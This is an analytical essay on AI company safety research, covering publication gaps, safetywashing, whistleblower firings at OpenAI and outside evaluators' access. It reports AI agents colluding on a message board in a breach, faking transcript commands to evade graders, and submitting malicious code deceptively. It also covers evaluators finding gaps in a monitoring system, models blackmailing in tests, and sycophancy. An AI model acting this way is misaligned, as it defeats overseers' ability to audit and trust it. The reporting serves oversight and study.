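Relative to their output, the companies published twice as much as the universities on accuracy, and inaccuracy is the failure that paying customers notice first. Nearly all of the overall gap between the two groups comes from medicine, misinformation and finance. Several of these universities have medical schools, so some of the gap in medicine would probably exist even if no company minded what its staff published. The two groups published equally little on persuasion and addictiveness, where commercial pressure should matter most.

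The method has several weaknesses. The keyword search counted any generative AI paper that mentioned a topic, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. Most of the others probably apply AI to finance rather than study its dangers there. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, where companies report much of their testing, and didn't collect papers from Meta's website. They name two different OpenAI models as the one that sorted papers into categories, which would make the sorting hard to repeat. Their totals also vary, with 1,527 company papers in one table and 1,272 in another. With the smaller totals, the shares would be about 5% and 7%, so the gap remains but is too small to support a large conclusion.

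The difference in attention is bigger, with company papers averaging 78 citations and university papers 22, so what the companies choose to study has more influence on everyone else. The true difference is probably even larger, because the count missed about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's main paper on training language models with human feedback.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the gap, since a company that publishes evidence of harm from its own product helps the people who are suing it. They also blame a philosophy that treats the model itself as the main danger, but this is hard to attribute to employment because it came from outside the companies and spread to universities too. Many of Anthropic's researchers would presumably study alignment wherever they worked. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* found that over 80% of collaborations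 among researchers at twelve conferences stayed within either safety or ethics. If the companies recruit mainly from the safety side, their staff will publish little about bias without anyone telling them to avoid it. None of these studies follows the same people before and after they joined a company, which would be a better test.

### Did commercial incentives predict the topics?

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covered only technical work on developing AI safely, and found 80 such papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were on human feedback and 24% on interpretability, and Anthropic wrote about two-thirds of the interpretability papers. None were on AI control, and only one was on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as deceptiveness,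 to study it.

Delaney and colleagues then asked how much each topic would help a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products. They expected companies to have little reason to take up model organisms. Within months, however, Anthropic's researchers had trained one, a model with a hidden aim, for their auditing exercise. Delaney and colleagues had deliberately left out what employees value because they couldn't tell how much it would affect a company's priorities, but employees' values seem to have mattered at Anthropic.

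A newer count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, covers 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified 2,328 of them as safety papers. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. Google DeepMind authors appear on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI authors on 74 and Anthropic authors on 51. Together that is at most about 10% of the safety papers, so the three companies are far from having a monopoly on published safety research. But the count leaves out reports and blog posts, where the companies put much of their work, and it includes only nine papers on control and five on model organisms.

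Research on users is scarce everywhere. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 about studies that collect data directly from people, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Researchers in every discipline did such studies less often than the value they placed on them would suggest. Technical researchers valued them less than social researchers did. The biggest obstacles were time and money. One interviewee had to drop a study that would have cost $300,000, while another said a computational paper costs under $1,000.

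Most people in this survey worked at universities, and only one interviewee worked in industry, so Bo and colleagues have little direct evidence about company staff. Their findings still weaken the case that company employment is what keeps researchers from studying users, because university supervisors also discouraged students from doing so. The companies have the money and the users, but some interviewees said that industry lacks the formal ethics review that universities have. Bo and colleagues also think the companies had begun to study real users only very recently. In 2025 OpenAI staff worked with MIT researchers on a randomised trial of how extended chatbot use affects wellbeing.

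### When safety research is also the product

The best example of safety work that a company can sell is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made up so much of Delaney and colleagues' 39%. It usually works like this:

1. People compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a separate model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*.
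3. They train the assistant to write answers that score highly.

In the standard version, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The original purpose was to teach a system goals that nobody could write down as a formula. A person can recognise a good summary more easily than define one.

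Before training on human feedback, a language model mostly continued whatever text it was given, so it might answer a question with more questions. In 2022 OpenAI researchers led by Long Ouyang reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on such feedback to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For a company selling an assistant, the feedback was more useful than a hundredfold increase in size. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

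The method was also safety research, since it reduced offensive answers and gave researchers a working technique whose failures they could study. The concern is that companies may neglect the rest of the agenda. Delaney and colleagues expected them to favour versions of the method that pay off quickly over speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges. Those speculative versions are meant for models whose work people can no longer assess, which is the problem that Superalignment was set up to solve. The 39% combines both kinds of work, including Superalignment's weak-to-strong paper, so it is little guide to the balance between them.

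### Safetywashing

If safety and usefulness overlap this much, a company could describe ordinary improvement as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how easy that would be. They took these steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning.
2. They combined the scores into one capability score per model, using the weighted mix along which the models differed most. This mix explained about 71% of the variation.
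3. They ranked the models by capability and again by their results on a safety test.
4. They measured how closely the two rankings agreed.

For the last step they used Spearman's correlation. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* is the number of models. If five models keep the same order except that the top two swap places, ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Unrelated rankings give about 0.

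Ren and colleagues measured how strongly two popular tests of alignment with human preferences correlated with capability. The correlation was 0.62 for Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, and 0.79 for MT-Bench, where a language model grades conversations. The capability tests correlated with one another at about 0.68 on average, so the alignment tests were about as closely related to capability as the capability tests were to each other. Training compute predicted the alignment scores about as well as capability did.

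This is a good reason to distrust safety claims based on user preference, but it is less damning than the title suggests. Few alignment researchers would cite a high Chatbot Arena ranking as evidence that a model isn't deceiving people. The models also ranged from very small to fairly large, which probably raised the correlations with general capabilities because tiny models do badly at nearly everything. Some other safety tests had low correlations, and Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which ones would. They showed that companies could safetywash, but they didn't show that any particular company had done so.

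Later work suggests that how closely safety scores track capability depends heavily on the measure. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety tests for AI agents on up to 22 models. One test, R-Judge, asks a model whether the record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Models with more general knowledge got higher headline scores on R-Judge. They also did better on a measure that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records (ρ = 0.71 on one knowledge test), but they were barely better at recognising harmless records as harmless (ρ = 0.16).

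A worse problem with the headline score is that a model can do well on it without assessing the records. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, so the program scores 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models tested.

More capable models can also look less safe. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse (ρ = −0.44 across 21 models). These results are exploratory. The independent researchers ran each model once per test, and one apparent trade-off among seven models disappeared when they tested 18. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm.

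Safety scores don't always follow capability, and whoever picks the measure, usually a company employee in the case of a system card, has a good deal of control over whether the next model looks safer.

### What stays unpublished

Companies can also hold papers back. In December 2020 Reuters reported that Google had added a review for papers on sensitive topics, and that in at least three cases it had asked authors not to present its technology in a negative light. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months. Neither report was specifically about alignment research. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's published output had already fallen steeply between 2023 and 2024, though the lab was also taking on more product work. Finke writes in *How much of AI labs research is safety*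 that safety researchers he knows at Google DeepMind seem to have more trouble getting permission to publish, a second-hand account that is consistent with the news reports.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some safety research private. Delaney and colleagues point out that a paper on defending a model may help people attack it, so work on robustness may be especially likely to go unpublished. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and publishing it would help competitors. Outsiders can't easily tell which reason applied to an unpublished paper.

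Secrecy also makes the companies' research look more focused on safety than it is. Finke estimated safety's share of their public output from the titles of posts and papers. Readers objected that the companies publish very little of the research that improves their best models, so this share overstates how much of their research is about safety. This may partly explain why 16% of company papers were about safety and reliability while Anthropic put only about 6% of its research compute into safety, though the two figures cover different companies and define safety differently. Finke also found that Anthropic's safety share was falling, but he accepted a reader's correction that he had missed the separate website where Anthropic posts much of its alignment work.

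Frontier models have become harder to study from outside the companies. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it declined to disclose the model's size, training data or training compute, citing competition and safety. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose. Its average fell from 58 to 40 over its last two releases, according to the 2026 AI Index, cited in *Frontier Lag* (2026). Chesterman and Loy warn in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that universities are finding it harder to reproduce or contest results about the systems that more and more research depends on.

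Outsiders can often repeat a company's method but not check its claims. Only OpenAI could rerun the weak-to-strong experiment on GPT-4, for example. Anthropic has posted an open-source replication of its auditing exercise, so other researchers can practise finding a model's hidden aim. But they can't repeat its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the model's internals and earlier versions from its training.

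### Is this like tobacco research?

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) compares the technology industry's funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. From the 1950s, American cigarette companies paid for research through a body that looked independent, and used it to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. The Abdallas argue that this kind of funding can buy a company a responsible image, influence over universities and the questions scientists ask, and sympathetic academics to put forward.

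The comparison with tobacco companies works best for the choice of research questions. A tobacco company didn't need falsified data if it could fund plenty of honest research into other causes of lung disease. Similarly, a company facing lawsuits over its chatbots could fund excellent work on future superintelligence while nobody studied the teenagers using its product. The numbers in Strauss and colleagues' table are consistent with this, but the universities also published very little on addictive chatbots.

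The comparison with tobacco is weaker in other respects. Cigarette companies denied the danger, whereas the leaders of several AI companies say in public that their technology could be catastrophic. Safety staff name their employer on their papers, so readers can allow for the conflict of interest more easily than they could with a secretly funded professor. But the AI case is worse in one way. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill could link smoking to lung cancer by interviewing hospital patients, without help from tobacco companies, whereas the best evidence about how a chatbot affects its users is in the company's logs.

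Defenders of in-house research reply that the companies publish findings against their own models and methods. A strong example is Anthropic's 2023 study of sycophancy, led by Mrinank Sharma, which found that leading chat assistants, including Anthropic's own Claude, tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. The researchers traced this partly to human feedback, the training method that made Anthropic's product sellable. Both the people rating the answers and the reward models trained on their ratings sometimes preferred a convincing, flattering answer to a correct one.

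"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models", a 2023 Anthropic paper, reported that the company's own assistant and its competitors' tended to tell users what they wanted to hear, and linked this partly to training on human feedback. Its publication counts against the idea that employment silences safety researchers. But the admission carried fairly little commercial risk, because competitors used the same method and had the same flaw. A company would risk more by publishing evidence that its product harmed users more than a rival's did. Publishing the flaw also didn't make the industry test for it. When OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, a year and a half after the paper, it still had no launch test for sycophancy.

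## What happens to safety staff who dissent from inside?

Anthropic's sycophancy researchers had their employer's approval to criticise its product. Staff who criticise their company without approval take a bigger risk. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose a large amount of money for criticising it.

### Silence in exchange for shares

That month Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticising the company or disclosing that the agreement existed. People who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who had quit that April, refused. He said the equity he expected to give up was about 85% of his family's wealth.

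Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the clause allowing it, and that he was embarrassed. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI that power. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity. It also released them from the ban on criticizing the company, except where the company had also agreed not to criticize them.

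OpenAI may well never have used the clause. The threat could work anyway, because former employees who kept quiet kept the money, and outsiders didn't know they had anything to disclose. The problem also went beyond exit papers. That July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could discourage staff from going to regulators. Senators sent the company questions about this, but the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, called the questions "not sufficient" to undo the chilling effect, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*.

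### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted researchers to be able to raise concerns internally and in public without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). They argued that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal conduct, but much of what worried them was legal. Eleven of the 13 were current or former OpenAI employees, and the four still at the company signed anonymously.

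The signatories asked companies for four commitments, which have fared differently.

| Request | What companies have done | What California law requires |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity | OpenAI dropped its ban; Anthropic promised not to use contracts that discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly | Contracts can't stop covered staff reporting catastrophic risks to officials or managers |
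| Give staff an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline and published its policy in October 2024 | Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel and brief directors on reports every quarter |
| Support open criticism, provided staff protect trade secrets | Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic criticise both companies online under their own names | Nothing |
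| Don't punish staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels fail | No known promise from a frontier company | Nothing |

The legal protections come from California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to investigate or fix the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the Act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

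SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists, outside researchers or the public. It also doesn't cover an engineer on a product team who finds something alarming, and who would have to rely on general whistleblower law. The signatories of the Right to Warn letter wanted going public to be a last resort, and accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process where one exists. Companies reasonably object that an employee who misjudges when the other channels have failed can irreversibly reveal a secret to a rival. Directing concerns to the attorney general is a sensible compromise, but only if that office has staff who can understand an alarming test result.

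### Why executives listen

The law explains only part of the change from anonymous signatures in 2024 to open criticism in 2026. Frontier companies also depend on a small number of people who can build better models. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios that pay packages for the most sought-after researchers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Companies also let them post more or less what they like on X. An OpenAI investor told her that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best people.

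This leverage seems to have had several effects. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. OpenAI, which had resisted regulation and the candidates who supported it, later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, a California bill for independent audits. Employees say they helped bring about this change. Curi also reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

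The employees are biased judges of their own influence. OpenAI's spokesperson instead credited what the company was seeing in its technology, and other sources told Curi that executives expected some regulation anyway and wanted to shape it. Better evidence comes from a source close to the Trump administration, who had no reason to flatter the researchers and complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI's policy work. So some of the influence is probably real, but these wins concern donations and legislation, and none held back a model. Safety researchers may also have less leverage than the people whose next idea will make a model better at coding.

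### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, staff at several frontier companies signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report, describes it as a call for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. Jasmine Wang, the OpenAI researcher who coined this use of "pacing", said it asked the American government to do the pacing. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her figure of 1,386 signatories, including herself. About 28% of them (394) were from OpenAI.

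Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of all frontier company employees, which implies a combined workforce of roughly 14,000 to 17,000. OpenAI's 394 signatories were about 7% of its staff if it employs about as many people as Anthropic, which had 5,300 in September. The share of researchers who signed was probably higher, since headcount includes salespeople and lawyers.

By contrast, more than 90% of OpenAI's staff backed the letter that helped bring Altman back in 2023. The 2026 signatories could lose money in a slowdown, which makes their number more impressive, but 7% of a company can't halt it by leaving. Altman and Amodei both endorsed the idea of pacing in September, after Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, so it is hard to credit the petition alone.

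### Three researchers and a leak

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang had co-led its safety cases programme, and the other two had worked on monitorability. Korbak had also been OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. All three had been outspoken. Shortly before the firings, Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

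The Hindustan Times account gives this sequence:

- **Summer:** Some AI company employees discussed building models that would reason for longer but write down fewer steps. Ryan Greenblatt, who was Redwood Research's chief scientist at the time, wrote a proposal asking companies not to build such models. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI chat channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.
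- **By August:** Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it.
- **The breach investigation:** METR contracted Greenblatt to help read the agents' logs. Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's own chat system and through Signal, an encrypted messaging app.
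- **1 September:** The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused".
- **Later in September:** OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically.
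- **1 October:** OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

OpenAI said the safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that the company told NPR that each researcher had broken its rules more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

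The researchers describe more specific explanations, which they say OpenAI gave them only in conversation.

| | The reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had dealt with a third party, METR, through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and he followed the rules as they stood while OpenAI was still writing them |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety groups, and had used disappearing messages | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything |
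| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported the one sensitive email she opened by mistake |

These explanations don't fully match the company's. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct and did not link the firings to METR. The spokeswoman also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. Perhaps OpenAI objected to something she did with an email, though she says she shared nothing. The three also wrote of a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo, but they say nobody ever put that allegation to them.

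Korbak says OpenAI put nothing in writing, and all three say they never received a written explanation of which information they had mishandled. OpenAI's public statements and the part of a staff memo that it gave to reporters don't identify the information, the recipient or the date of any violation.

### What could explain it

OpenAI has legitimate reasons to worry about leaks and to keep quiet about staff discipline. The design of its models is among its most valuable secrets. When Anthropic agreed in October to give METR employee-like access, it also told its staff not to share model architectures. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that police had arrested a man a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging OpenAI's meeting rooms. Disappearing messages on a personal phone prevent an investigator from checking what someone sent. Korbak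 calls the setting basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley. That may be true, but there may still be reason not to use it for company business.

All three researchers deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. The researchers argue that the article damaged their own work on cross-company limits. That is a fair point, but someone worried about a less readable model might also leak news of it to warn others, so motive is weak evidence here.

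They suspect a pretext because of their record as critics, the timing and the lack of specifics. There is also a precedent in OpenAI's firing of Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for sending the board a security warning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI told Aschenbrenner exactly what he was fired for, and that this made the company look worse. That might explain why it has been less forthcoming this time.

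After the firings, Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Nothing published so far rules out a genuine breach, a pretext or a blunder, and OpenAI may have had different reasons for firing each of the three researchers.

### The letter and the reply

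On 8 October the three published a letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They asked OpenAI to keep Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access, to preserve monitorability, to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns internally and externally, and to write down how employees may work with outside safety groups. Korbak and colleagues didn't ask for their jobs back. The letter ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan staff had used in 2023 to get Altman reinstated.

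OpenAI had answered before the letter became public. A research leader told staff on 7 October that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." Mowshowitz is right that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it. The better test he proposes is whether OpenAI writes clear, good rules for staff who talk to outsiders.

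OpenAI took a step in that direction on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will assess its models, and includes a protocol for their discussions with employees. Under the terms that Apollo Research described, its assessors can't publish information from those discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say publicly when OpenAI has declined to attest. The restriction protects the company from rumour and careless remarks, but it also means that a claim resting only on an employee's word won't reach the public by this route, even if it's true. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the three see the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise.

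Twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and they wanted a promise that OpenAI wouldn't fire whistleblowers for sharing safety information. They set a deadline of 13 November.

Casar's letter also alleged, citing the New York Times, that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). If that account is accurate, the employees used the approved channel and were right, but their warning changed nothing, which may matter more than the firings. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI,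 alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the breach on 16 November, blaming a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. SB 53 also lets safety staff make reports to his office.

### What a colleague would conclude

An OpenAI researcher might learn that a monitor has been off for a week and think METR ought to know. Before October she would have asked whether this was confidential. Now she may also wonder whether the app she uses, or the number of conversations she has had, could get her fired, and OpenAI hasn't described any violation she could compare her conduct with. If she has $4.5 million in unvested stock, the average that Anthropic's accounts imply for its own staff, a 1% chance of dismissal means an expected loss of $45,000, while almost all the benefit of speaking up would go to other people. OpenAI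 gave up its claim on vested equity in 2024, but employees who lose their jobs usually lose their unvested stock.

She can't tell whether OpenAI was punishing a serious breach or getting rid of critics, so her calculation is the same either way. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is an interested party, and nobody has surveyed the staff, so the size of the effect is unknown.

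There is also a good argument on the company's side. Executives will tell safety staff about a new model design only if they trust them to keep it confidential. If OpenAI tolerated leaks, it might keep safety researchers out of meetings about such designs, and researchers who haven't heard of a dangerous plan can't object to it. If the three did break the rules badly, firing them could have protected their colleagues' access.

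Safety researchers are unusually exposed because their work involves the company's most sensitive information and frequent contact with outsiders, often in situations that no written policy covers. A determined search of their phones and inboxes will probably find something to hold against them. An employer could therefore easily find a pretext, and one with an honest reason would struggle to prove that it wasn't a pretext. The 394 people who signed the petition were safer, because they acted together and in public and disclosed no secrets.

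SB 53 would have done little to protect the three for what OpenAI says they did, since neither METR nor Greenblatt is on the list of people to whom staff may report. The law might cover what they said inside the company. Balesni had raised concerns with senior people about less readable designs, and Korbak had complained that METR wasn't getting enough access. If a court found that concerns like these met the law's standard and contributed to the firings, OpenAI would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway, which would mean producing details it has so far not disclosed.

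The NASA officials who objected to the 2006 shuttle launch kept their jobs, whereas the three OpenAI researchers had lost theirs a week before they wrote to the board's safety committee. OpenAI could require that committee to review the dismissal of any safety researcher before it takes effect, which would be a simpler safeguard than one that needs a court. The directors could read the evidence without publishing it, and staff would know that someone other than the accused person's managers had seen it.

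## Can outsiders check the companies' safety work?

Employees who find a problem may not be free to talk about it, and a company that reports on itself chooses what to include. Outside assessors could help with both problems, but they depend on the company for access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that assessors often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time, which can weaken their results. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means in practice.

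### From the public model to a desk inside

An assessor who can use only the public model has the same access as any customer. This can be enough to show that a model does something bad, because one clear example proves it, but it can't show that the model never does. Filters may hide what the underlying model can do, and companies often withhold the model's full reasoning. In Anthropic's auditing exercise, the team with a customer's access was the only one that failed to find the model's hidden aim.

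Early access lets assessors test a model before its public release, sometimes with the filters off. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a web browser for its user, and kept testing it after release. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker, then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time.

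But early access usually covers only models that a company plans to release, which would have excluded the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Assessors also get only the version the company provides. The group that tested GPT-4 in 2023 did not have the final version and could not train the model further.

Companies also worry about handing over a model's weights, and assessors worry that a company that sees their test questions will train on them. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a digest from MINT Research, describes a trial with a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, that kept both the weights and the questions secret. Google and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) first approved the code that would run the test. The encrypted questions and weights then went into a sealed part of Google's hardware, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade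 the answers. The method protects the test from cheating, but the assessor still learns only how the model answers questions.

Assessors with access to internal records can judge whether the evidence supports a company's conclusions. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it received answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Such assessors are still unlikely to find a problem that nobody wrote down, or one in a document they didn't know to request.

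Standing access inside the company is the best way to find those. An outsider who could read OpenAI's internal chat in May 2026 might have learned that a team had noticed the agents' message board, and might then have asked what happened next.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, METR published its view of what outsiders would need to investigate an incident like the Hugging Face breach. According to The Decoder, METR said they should be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. The next day METR agreed terms with OpenAI for an investigation. The terms allowed METR to read the transcripts and interview staff, but not to run the models or search the training data.

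*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms. Wijk and Cotra were from METR and Greenblatt from Redwood Research. OpenAI planned a two-day visit to its offices and later invited them back twice, for six days in all. It set the period they could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, internal inquiry or planned fixes. They also couldn't ask how training had produced the behaviour or whether it belonged to a wider pattern.

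They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to request data. Nor could they run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers. At first they had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. They tested the larger set as follows:

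1. They picked 100 of the agents' messages at random.
2. They searched the transcripts for the action that had written each message.
3. From the share they could trace, they estimated that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main board.

This is a good way to check data that somebody else has selected. If OpenAI had limited them to two days, their report would have relied on fewer than a quarter as many transcripts.

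About 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, which matters more to anyone who hopes to audit AI systems from their logs. They did this to get past the check they expected the grader to make on their methods. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained commands faked this way. The investigators found only small trials, but they couldn't rule out cleverer cases that they had missed.

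OpenAI published its own report on the same day, partly informed by this work. The investigators didn't see that report beforehand and weren't asked to confirm its claims, so it is difficult to tell which findings OpenAI would have published without their work.

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), too much for three people to read, so they gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. Sol made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the view of whichever agent it was reading about. When one agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they couldn't rule out that Sol had lied to them.

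OpenAI could remove any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report except the general terms of the work. The private version quoted more than 100 pieces of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. Wijk and colleagues stated that, apart from the cuts they described, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admitted that their concern not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had affected their editing. They stand by their conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences are milder as a result.

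### What "employee-like access" became

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access inside a company, should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI, and days later the company said they should have "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company employees watch them work.

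Anthropic told Reuters that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew had control over their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. By 8 October the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had reportedly progressed, and a week later Anthropic announced its agreement with METR.

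By then METR and Redwood had already tried out a form of embedded work at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to look for ways around the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and they found several. OpenAI reported that it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't verified this, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The public got a summary of the 61-page report OpenAI received. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so, so readers can't conclude from a lack of visible redactions that nothing was removed.

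The table compares this pilot with the two arrangements that followed.

| | OpenAI pilot, July–August | Anthropic and METR, October | OpenAI's first phase, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | One each from METR and Redwood | Six from METR | Four organisations, including six people from Apollo Research |
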